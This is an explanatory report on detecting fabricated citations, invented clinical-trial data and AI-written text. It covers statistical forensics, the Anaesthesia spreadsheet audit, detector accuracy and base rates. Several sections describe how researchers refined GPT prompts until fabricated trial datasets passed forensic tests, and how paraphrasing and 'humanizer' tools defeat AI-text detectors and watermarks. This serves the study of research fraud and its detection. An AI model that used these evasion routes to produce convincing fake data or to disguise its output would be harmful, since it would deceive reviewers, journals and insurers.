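Fake references get through partly because reviewers seldom look for them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two probable fakes in roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and at USENIX Security. Some award-winning papers also contained probable fakes. Money is not the main obstacle to checking, since an automated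 scan of all the papers from one conference cost about four cents per paper.

### Five checking tools compared

A scan of references is useful only if people can keep up with its false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems and 71 without.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
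|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one problem but also flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. HalRef is designed for papers in ACL's format, which may explain the poor result.

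The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. The problems included wrong DOIs and mismatched venues as well as invented works, so the table doesn't show how many fabrications each tool would catch.

Despite RefChecker's false alarms, Russinovich and colleagues usually classed fewer than 1% of references as fabricated when they used it for their conference audit. They counted only non-existent works and seriously wrong author lists, ignored differences in year or venue, and ran a second web search on anything unresolved. A tool's false positive rate therefore probably depends largely on which discrepancies its user counts.

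### Invented works in Google Scholar

A lookup is also reliable only if the databases list only real works, which is becoming less true. Google Scholar can contain an entry based only on other papers' reference lists. The invented paper by Chen, Kumar and Yang has such an entry, and Sakai and colleagues found at least two papers that cite it. Someone who searches for the title and stops at the first match would conclude that the paper exists.

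Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had become much more common since 2024 in all four of their collections. Their own audit would have missed an invented work that enough authors had copied, because they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title.

The entries also spread the fakes. An author who imports a reference from Google Scholar into a reference manager can cite an invented paper without using AI. AI research assistants that search the same databases can pick it up too, so giving a model a search tool doesn't fully prevent it from citing invented papers.

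A database entry may only repeat someone else's mistake, so the remedy is to find the work itself on the publisher's site or in the conference proceedings. Sakai and colleagues recommend taking citation details from primary sources such as arXiv or ACL's archive.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

As with court cases, finding a cited work doesn't show that it supports the sentence citing it. Zhao and colleagues think unsupported claims are more common than invented sources and harder to detect, but they did not measure them. The problem isn't new; Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study that found computing education researchers did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited.

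Comparing a claim with its source can be harder in science than in law, because the claim may depend on one table in an article that the checker can't open without a subscription.

A fabricated citation can still be a warning sign of this problem. Authors who cite a paper that doesn't exist cannot have read it, and they may not have read the others on the list. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with fabricated citations, the real references leaned towards prominent authors, as the fakes did. This gives the suspicion some indirect support, since it suggests that AI had recommended some of the real references too.

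### Penalties

Conferences have responded more forcefully than journals. In 2026, ACL's programme chairs rejected more than 100 already accepted papers over fake references. An automated system flagged possible fakes, and senior reviewers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The authors may resubmit through the normal process. The chairs did not name the system, but one of them, David Jurgens, created HalRef. HalRef's results in Badalova and Mayr's test show why human confirmation matters.

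ICLR, another AI conference, treats fabricated references as an ethics violation and rejects the paper, but only after a senior reviewer has found concrete evidence. After an outside analysis found fabricated references in at least 53 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025, that conference's board seemed unsure what to do, according to the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

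EMNLP, a language technology conference, planned to check every reference in every paper submitted in 2026, using software from GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools. According to GPTZero, a single unverifiable reference could get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic punishment because an author may have copied a fake reference from a database in good faith. They would give authors checking tools before submission and ask for corrections when a paper contains only a few fakes. ACL's chairs were stricter and held authors responsible for confirming that every source exists, regardless of where a fake came from.

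ArXiv now suspends authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as citations to non-existent papers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. After the suspension, some authors may submit only peer-reviewed work, usually until they have done so three times. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

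Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the Lancet audit.

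## Can statistical tests expose fabricated research data?

A paper can cite only real sources and still report a trial that never took place. Statistical tests may expose the fabrication, because real measurements follow patterns that are hard to invent. Some tests need only the averages printed in the paper, while others need the full dataset, usually a spreadsheet with one row per patient. When one medical journal began asking for these spreadsheets routinely, its editor found far more false data than before.

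### Impossible averages

The simplest test is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with whole numbers and that their average answer was 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

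GRIM is a within-document check that is strict for small groups. With 28 people, an average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits, so an invented average has a 28% chance of passing. Five invented averages would all pass about once in 580 attempts. The test gets weaker as groups get larger, and with 100 or more people every two-decimal average is possible. GRIM suited the four pizza studies from a Cornell University laboratory that *Statistical heartburn* examines, because almost all their averages came from fewer than 100 people.

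A paper can fail the test because of a small, innocent reporting mistake. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The authors could clear this up by sharing the answers.

GRIM can catch invented averages but not invented answers. If a chatbot makes up 28 answers and a program averages them correctly, the result always passes, just as a fake receipt passes an arithmetic check if software adds up its prices. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that other tests of published statistics have the same limitation.

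### Last digits and Benford's law

A checker who has the full dataset can count how often each last digit appears. In precise measurements, each should appear about 10% of the time. The same is roughly true of adults' ages. In a trial of 300 adults, about 60 should have an age ending in 7 or 8. Fewer than one in 10,000 such trials would have 90 or more by chance alone.

Before running the test, the checker needs to know how people recorded the numbers. The Barthel Index, a common score of how well patients manage daily tasks, goes up in steps of five, so every genuine score ends in 0 or 5. Genuine blood pressures also have an uneven spread of final digits if nurses round them to the nearest ten.

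First digits follow a different pattern, known as Benford's law. In many collections of numbers, the share that start with the digit d is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and only 4.6% start with 9. Growth helps explain this, because a town of 10,000 people has to double in size before its population starts with a 2, while a town of 90,000 needs to grow by only 11% to reach 100,000. At a steady growth rate, a town therefore spends much longer with a population that starts with 1. The effect fades in later digits, and by the fourth, every digit has a share between 9.98% and 10.02%, which is why last-digit tests expect equal shares.

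Auditors use Benford's law on financial records, but it doesn't apply to most clinical trial measurements. The numbers need to range from small to very large, as river lengths and city populations do. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres start with 1, so a checker who applied the law to them would flag honest studies. The test also needs a lot of data. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, suggest at least 200 values. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, put the minimum at 250 and conclude that psychology data rarely meet the conditions for using the law.

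Where the law does apply, checking data against it can work well. Eckhartt and Ruxton tried this on five datasets about animal behaviour, two of them from papers that a publisher had retracted over problems with the data. In the standard test they used, a score above about 15.5 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The retracted datasets scored 251 and 297. The other three, which nobody had publicly questioned, scored 19, 8 and 9, so one of them also narrowly failed. The retracted datasets were several times larger, which makes departures from the law easier to detect, but the gap is too wide for size alone to explain.

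Eckhartt and Ruxton also report two other statistics for each dataset, and these are inconsistent with each other. By their formulas, one should be the square of the other, but for the first retracted dataset the figures are 12.53 and −1.44, and 1.44 squared is only 2.07. The figures are off by about the same factor in all five datasets, which points to a single error in a formula rather than invented results. The scores above don't depend on either statistic.

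### Missing correlations

In real data, some measurements rise and fall together. In Crone and Green's example, people who score high on depression also tend to score high on anxiety. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means the two measurements have no straight-line relationship.

Correlations are hard to fake because there are so many of them. A dataset with nine variables has 36 pairs, and a forger who makes each variable look right on its own may still get the correlations between them wrong. But the checker has to know what the correlations should be, usually from earlier studies, so this is an external check. It is least useful for a new treatment or an unusual group of patients, where there are few earlier studies to compare with.

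### The fake eye-surgery trial

In November 2023, the Italian eye researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a demonstration of how easily GPT-4 could fabricate a clinical trial. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the fake trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant in 160 male and 140 female patients. Its data showed better results for one operation, whereas a real trial with 77 participants had found in 2010 that the two gave similar results for up to two years.

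The journal Nature asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found that many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eye measurements before and after surgery were also uncorrelated.

The epidemiologist Matthias Wjst also obtained the dataset and checked it with what he called a "quick & dirty" script. His blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, lists seven flaws, some of which Wilkinson and Lu had also found. Some could be noticed without statistics, since surgeons had apparently performed planned operations at weekends and no values were missing, which Wjst considered impossible in real life. The second and third digits of two measurements were also unevenly distributed.

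However, Wjst disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about one test and did not expect vision before surgery to correlate strongly with vision afterwards. This is reasonable because a successful transplant replaces the damaged cornea that caused the poor vision. A correlation test is only as reliable as the checker's knowledge of the disease, and even careful checkers can disagree about what correlation to expect.

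Wilkinson was not very worried about AI at the time. He told Hanson in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that every GPT dataset he had looked at was "pretty poor" and would fail even modest scrutiny. He thought that most data fraud was the work of people with little skill, who wouldn't know what to ask a chatbot for. In the same article, Taloni replied to this kind of criticism by saying that the team had used one simple prompt, whereas a real forger who noticed a problem could ask for a correction.

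### What happened when researchers fixed the flaws

Taloni, Coco and seven colleagues, who now included Wjst, then tested this idea in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They invented three studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In November 2024 they had the standard version of GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for these studies and ran 304 tests on them.

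The tests found 103 signs of fabrication, a rate of 33.9%. Names that did not match the patient's sex, first visits at weekends and correlations below 0.1 each appeared 12 times, presumably once in every dataset. The team also found nine errors in calculating ages and seven cases of repetitive last digits.

The researchers next built a customised version of GPT, with instructions based on the earlier test results, and used it to make 12 refined datasets. In these, 304 tests found 14 signs of fabrication (4.6%). The number of signs fell by 86%, although the paper reports 29.3% fewer, which is the difference in percentage points (33.9 minus 4.6). Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic, while the others still had faults such as a suspicious distribution of values.

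The refined datasets may have been even more convincing than their 14 failed tests make them seem, because honest data also fail some tests by chance. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine data, a common setting in statistics, data from real trials would fail about 15 of 304 tests, one more than the refined datasets did. Running the same tests on real eye-surgery data would show whether 14 is unusually high.

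The result partly supports both sides. Taloni was right that the flaws were fixable, and it took only one round of changes. But the researchers who fixed them included experts in detecting such data, and they had just seen which tests the first datasets failed. Wilkinson's low-skill forger has neither advantage, unless someone else shares the instructions. Even with both advantages, the researchers got only four of the 12 datasets past the tests.

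### Newer models

A study from Japan gives some idea of what newer models do without this kind of help. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) wanted artificial records of hip-fracture patients for legitimate purposes, such as testing software without exposing anyone's medical history. They gave three AI models the average, spread and range of each measurement in 1,000 real records, but no correlations. They then asked each model once to invent 1,000 patients with plausible relationships between the measurements.

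Gemini reproduced the averages almost perfectly, and Claude came close. GPT was further off. All three models got some of the correlations badly wrong.

| Measurements compared | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Independence on admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
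| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

Claude's correlation of 0.016 is the easiest error to catch. It means that patients who stayed in hospital for months tended to get no more rehabilitation than those who left within weeks, which a physiotherapist would find absurd. Most of the other errors are harder to spot. A reviewer without the real figure would have little reason to question Gemini's 0.837. Several of the invented correlations are also too strong.

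Some of the invented patient records also broke simple rules. In Claude's data, 24 patients received more rehabilitation than Japan's payment rules would allow in the days available, and one started it on or after the day of discharge. In GPT's data, 44 patients had a partial hip replacement for a type of fracture that was not treated that way in any of the 1,000 real patients. Momosaki and colleagues call this treatment unusual but not impossible for that fracture. Gemini's data contained none of these faults.

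The study also supports Wjst's suspicion of datasets with no missing data. Of the 23,843 hospital records that otherwise qualified, 49% lacked at least one of the 12 values the researchers needed. Clinical trials usually keep more complete records than hospitals do, but a trial with no missed visits or measurements is still worth questioning.

Momosaki and colleagues did not ask the models to check or correct their output, because they were not trying to fool anyone. They also ran each model only once, and stronger models have come out since. Their results suggest that a single request in 2026 could still produce data that an expert would question, but they don't show how well a determined forger would do.

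### What one journal found in the spreadsheets

The best evidence on how these tests work in practice comes from the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, whose editor John Carlisle examined 526 clinical trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data. He found false data in six (2%) of the other 373 trials, for which he had only the paper and its summaries.

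That comparison exaggerates the value of the spreadsheets, because at first Carlisle asked for them only when a trial already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal requested them from everyone in the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Comparing all the trials before and after the change is fairer.

| Trials submitted | Number | With patient spreadsheets | With false data found |
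|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 314 | 16 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| After the change | 212 | 137 (65%) | 61 (29%) |

False data probably did not become seven times as common in 2019. If they were equally common throughout, the journal's earlier approach found only about 13% of what the later one would have. Carlisle found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets (43%) he received after the change, so the high rate did not come only from selecting suspicious trials.

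Carlisle had also tested the summaries in every paper. When a trial assigns patients to groups at random, chance determines how much the groups differ in age, weight and so on at the start. Groups that are much too similar or too different suggest a problem. He calculated how likely the reported figures were, and 25 trials had a probability below 1%, when chance alone would have produced about five. But 61 of the 73 trials with false data were above that cut-off, so this test would have missed 84% of them.

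In a few papers, the published results were enough to expose fabrication without the underlying spreadsheet. One paper reported 32 percentages, each corresponding to an even number of patients. If the counts were independent and equally likely to be odd or even, this would happen in about one in four billion trials. Copying each patient's row once would produce this pattern.

Carlisle often found copied data in the spreadsheets. In one, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, he saw the repeated blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. By then, he had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. In another trial, he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision. Its authors explained that a medical student, whom they had not credited, had made up the data.

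Carlisle counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false whether or not anyone had intended to deceive, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be honest errors. He classed 40 of the 153 trials (26%) as more serious "zombie" trials because he thought the false data would have led to retraction. Mo and colleagues describe this 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle's category also covers incompetence. Carlisle made these judgements himself and acknowledged that his suspicion of certain countries might have influenced them.

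The trials also predate ChatGPT. Many of the forgers had copied and pasted blocks of cells, presumably because typing thousands of believable numbers is tedious. A language model can generate thousands of different values in minutes, so a search for repeated blocks will probably catch fewer AI-made datasets than human-made ones. We therefore can't infer much from Carlisle's 44% about how many AI-made trials the same methods would expose.

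In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) later re-examined 209 of the trials from the journal's final year of checks. They classed 35 as bad enough to retract, and the journal had patient data for all 35. These trials tended to have fewer authors, and none had more than one site, but the researchers found no reliable way to recognise them from the papers alone. Only six of the 209 manuscripts came with openly available data, and another 28 offered it on request. For most of the 209 trials, a reader of the published paper could not run the tests that found the problems.

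## How do consistency checks compare with detectors of AI-written text?

A text detector examines only a document's wording, so it needs no case database, patient spreadsheet or hospital file. The best detectors now recognise nearly all unedited AI prose and rarely flag human writing. They can do much worse when someone has reworded the text, and they have little to examine on a receipt or payslip.

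### What text detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Language models favour likely words, so their text is usually easier for another language model to predict than a person's is. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities of the n words)^(1/n)

Suppose a medical letter says "The patient made a full recovery", and the model gives the last three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and almost 1. Their product is about 1/8, so the perplexity over those words is about the cube root of 8, which is 2. If the letter instead says "The patient made surprisingly quick progress", and the last three words have probabilities of 1/50, 1/8 and 1/20, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20. A detector would rate the first version as more likely to be AI-written. But a doctor might well write "a full recovery" too, so a detector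 needs many more than three words.

According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero's detector combines perplexity with a measure of how much perplexity varies across the text. The competing products Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. A classifier can pick up differences that nobody has named, but it may miss text from a model unlike those in its training examples.

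A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generator adds to its wording. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme in which each word determines a secret division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the generator favours green words for the next position. If a person's next word is equally likely to be on either list, a 200-word passage they write will contain about 100 green words. A person would almost never use 150 by chance.

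Watermarks, like signed provenance data in an image file, work only if the generator adds them. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major generators would have to use watermarks, because otherwise people could switch to one that doesn't.

### A limit on accuracy

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. Suppose the test that best separates them picks out 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. TV is then 0.2. The limit is:

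AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68.

The formula holds because a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models got better at imitating people.

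Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that the conclusion is too pessimistic, because TV grows as the detector gets more text. Suppose an AI uses a certain type of word 60% of the time and people use it 50% of the time. For a single word, TV is 0.1 and the limit on AUROC is just under 0.6. For 100 words chosen independently, TV is about 0.69 and the limit rises to 0.95. Words in real prose depend on each other, so the improvement may be slower. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that the text needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if TV halves, a detector needs about four times as much.

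The two results are compatible. The reply helps someone investigating a suspected bot account with thousands of posts, but not a clerk who has a single four-line certificate and no more text to collect.

### How well current detectors work

The limit is not yet a practical problem for ordinary AI prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés, and on imitations by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off using the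 same passages.

Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 in every genre. By Sadasivan's formula, this requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.93 between human and AI writing, so the two were still very different in this test.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Three models wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt and another 297 from five samples of a particular author's work, with instructions to imitate the style.

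| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, basic prompt | Recall, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | over 99% | 82% |

Imitation evaded detection most often in scientific writing, where recall fell to between 71% and 76%. Nobody had paraphrased or edited these passages, so the drop came from the prompt alone.

The low false positive rates also depend on how people treat uncertain verdicts. Some detectors label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled them as AI, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted lower confidence.

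### What rewriting does to detectors

Many honest writers draft a text themselves and ask AI to improve it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested five freely available detectors on this kind of text, with cut-offs that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing. The two best caught 91% and 94% of texts that AI had written directly, but flagged only 31% and 15% of human texts that AI had rewritten. They still caught 78% and 83% of AI texts that the same AI had rewritten.

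Commercial detectors flag more of this polished human writing. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

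The researchers then put the AI versions, including abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch, through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors. Both detectors missed at least about 96% of the reworded texts. They were therefore much more likely to flag an author who openly used AI to polish an abstract than one who had AI write it and then disguised the text.

Pangram had done much better against another humanizer, StealthGPT, in the study by Jabarian and Imas. It still caught almost all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. The studies show that a detector's success against one humanizer is a poor guide to its success against the next. They don't show which humanizer is stronger, because they used different texts and software versions.

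Watermarks can fail in a similar way. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages with another AI model, and the watermark detector's recall fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Some detectors do worse than guessing on recent AI rewrites. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from US government news and speeches in a deliberately stereotypical AI style. Two detectors based on perplexity had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human originals as more AI-like than the rewrites. Wang and colleagues could not explain this result.

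### How "delve" came and went

People also look for words that chatbots overuse, the best known being "delve". *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the use of "delve" across scholarly databases rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 8.9% for "investigate".

Words that suggest a text was written by AI can stop being useful signs within a few years. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in every paper from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose over the same years from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. A list of suspicious words from 2024 would therefore include several that have since gone out of fashion.

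Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, argue that writers learned to remove words that researchers had publicised as signs of ChatGPT. In arXiv abstracts, "delve" and similar words began to decline in April 2024, just after that publicity. Geng and Trotta argue that the release of GPT-4o in May, which others credited for the decline, would have caused a later drop. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which is too common to look suspicious, kept rising.

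Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found in *Beyond Via* that newer models have also stopped using "delve" and "intricate", while "via" and "beyond" have become more common in paper titles. The timing suggests that writers started the decline, and the newer models probably helped return "delve" to its old level.

Words that AI underuses may remain useful signs of AI text for longer than words it overuses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that an author can easily replace a suspicious word but would find it harder to add missing ones naturally. In arXiv abstracts, even "the" and "of" have become less common, and most of the models that Geng and colleagues tested use them less than people do. These small differences help measure AI use across thousands of papers, but they are weak evidence about a single short document.

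Replacing "delve" with "examine" changes only the style. If the sentence cites an invented court case, a lookup will still fail.

### Wording and content

A text detector can flag an honest record, such as an accurate letter from a doctor who uses an AI scribe, and pass a false one. The hospital's records contradicted the forged Hobart certificate, but if Worker's partner wrote it without AI, a detector would have had no AI wording to find.

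Even when a detector correctly identifies AI-written text, it doesn't check whether the content is true. A detector could have shown that AI wrote the urologist's letter about psychedelic mushrooms, which the urologist already knew, but not that the patient had never taken the mushrooms. For the same reason, Badalova and Mayr consider text detectors unsuitable for finding fabricated citations, which is the purpose of the citation-checking tools they tested.

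Consistency checks have the opposite limitation, since they don't show who or what wrote a document. An accurate AI-written letter passes every consistency check, which is the right result for an insurer checking whether a patient was in hospital, but not for a teacher checking whether a student wrote an essay.

Short records are a particular problem for text detectors. In Jabarian and Imas's separate test of passages under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI-written reviews and blog posts, depending on the model and genre, while Pangram missed at most 7%. The researchers left out Originality.ai because it rejected some of the passages as too short.

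Those passages were free prose, but a certificate stating that someone "is unfit for work from 3 to 7 March" uses the same words whether a doctor, a forger or a chatbot fills in the dates. The wording of genuine and forged versions is then almost identical, so TV is close to zero. A longer document doesn't help the detector if the extra text is also standard wording. A consistency check can still compare the two dates with a roster or an appointment record.

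AI-edited documents give a text detector even less evidence. The forged loan documents in the study by Ren and colleagues kept the banks' and employers' own sentences, so a text detector that correctly classified this standard wording as human-written would have missed the forgery.

### When using both helps

A text detector can help decide which documents to check first. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints by people who sued in US federal courts without a lawyer. It estimated that 13.9% of the complaints not written on standard forms have shown signs of AI drafting since generative AI became widely available. These contained more citations than the others, and AI may have invented some of them, so a court that can't look up every citation could start with these complaints. But a flag isn't evidence that a citation is false, and a court that checked only flagged complaints would miss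 any fabricated citations in the rest.

Both methods are also useful when AI authorship would contradict something a person has said. In the Nebraska case, for example, a text detector could have given some evidence about the lawyer's claim that nobody used AI to write the part of the brief with the fictitious citations. That evidence would be weak for a short passage or one that someone had polished with AI, so drafts and editing histories would be better evidence.

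Across large collections, errors about individual texts matter less, so wording helped Zhao and colleagues to link the rise in fabricated citations to AI.

Rewriting a text to evade a detector can introduce errors that a consistency check can find. Wang and colleagues compared texts before and after rewriting by 11 commercial humanizers. Depending on the tool, the humanizers changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only examples or terms, so changing them did not necessarily make the text false. When only numbers and names are counted, the range is 11% to 58%.

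If a humanizer changes an amount in a letter supporting an insurance claim, the letter may evade a text detector but disagree with the attached invoice. Nobody can rely on such changes, because each commercial tool processed only 20 relevant documents and a freely available humanizer preserved at least 97% of the numbers and names in government texts. Wang and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice the changes.

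## How often do genuine documents fail the same checks?

Genuine documents also contain mistakes, so a consistency check can flag them as well as forgeries. The best figures on honest mistakes come from medical journals. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* covers 66 surveys of reference accuracy, found in searches up to 2007. The median error rate was 38%.

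Honest authors also misdescribe their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements, published between 1984 and 2022, with the sources they cited. Of these statements, 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has barely changed since the 1980s, so citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is weak evidence that AI wrote the text.

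Most errors in references are small. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked one issue of an Indian journal of children's surgery and found errors in 29 of 106 references. The errors included 22 wrong co-author names, seven wrong first authors and two wrong first pages. Mohta could not verify another eight references, which were mainly to textbooks and other non-journal publications. A program that searches only journal databases would probably report those eight as missing.

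Clinical trial papers contain honest errors too. According to *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, 24 of 127 trial papers (19%) had a published correction. The true share with errors is presumably higher, because some errors go unnoticed. One paper gave the length of a study as 158 weeks instead of 216, an error that checking the trial's dates could expose. Another labelled standard errors as standard deviations. In a trial of 100 patients, that mistake makes the spread look a tenth of its true size, so honest data can look invented.

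Error rates for invoices, payslips and bank statements are harder to find, but official financial records can be wrong. IBTimes UK's *71,000 Graduates Given Wrong Student Loan Balances After HMRC Error* (2026) attributes the errors to mistakes by the Student Loans Company and the British tax office, HMRC. A genuine statement showing one of those balances could differ from the graduate's own records.

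### Mismatches without a mistake by the author

Many documents fail consistency checks even though the person who submitted them did nothing wrong. Of the 828 apparent author mismatches that Denny and colleagues reviewed, 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference and 150 were committee reports and similar documents, which people cite in many formats. Another 225 had a wrong author list, usually because someone had left out a name.

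Genuine documents in a loan file can conflict because the applicant has moved house, as Ren and colleagues note, or because banks hide different digits of an account number. For example, one document might show 40735128 as ****5128 and another as 40****28, and a simple program would treat these as different numbers.

Names vary between documents too. A Russian woman named Юлия may be Iuliia in her passport and Yulia on her payslip, because her name can be written in the Latin alphabet in more than one way. A comparison that requires identical spelling would flag her file, as well as the file of anyone who changed their name after marrying.

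Rounding can make correct totals look wrong. If a company reports its accounts in thousands, two expenses of 1,400 each appear as 1, while their total of 2,800 appears as 3.

Scanning software adds errors of its own. Lonkar gives the example of a misplaced decimal point that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. A program that expects English punctuation may also misread "1.250,00 EUR", the usual way to write the same amount in much of Europe.

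The database used for comparison may also contain errors. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* reports at least one error in 279 of 281 Google Scholar records. About a fifth had a wrong title, and a similar share had a wrong author.

### How many flagged documents are really false?

The answer depends on the base rate as well as on the check:

share of flagged documents that are false = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

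Suppose an office receives 1,000 receipts, of which 10 are false, and uses a check that performs as well as Claude did in the receipt study by Zhang and colleagues. With a recall of 97.2%, it would flag about 10 false receipts. With a false positive rate of 7.0%, it would also flag about 69 of the 990 genuine ones. Only 12% of the 79 flagged receipts would be false.

The table compares this with Gemini's results in the same study, at base rates of 1% and 10%.

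| False receipts among 1,000 | Check | False receipts flagged | Genuine receipts flagged | Share of flagged receipts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 69 | 12% |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 23 | 26% |
| 100 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 63 | 61% |
| 100 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81 | 21 | 80% |

A flagged receipt is therefore much more likely to be false in an office where one receipt in ten is false than in an office where one in a hundred is. At the lower rate, most of the receipts that either model flags come from honest people.

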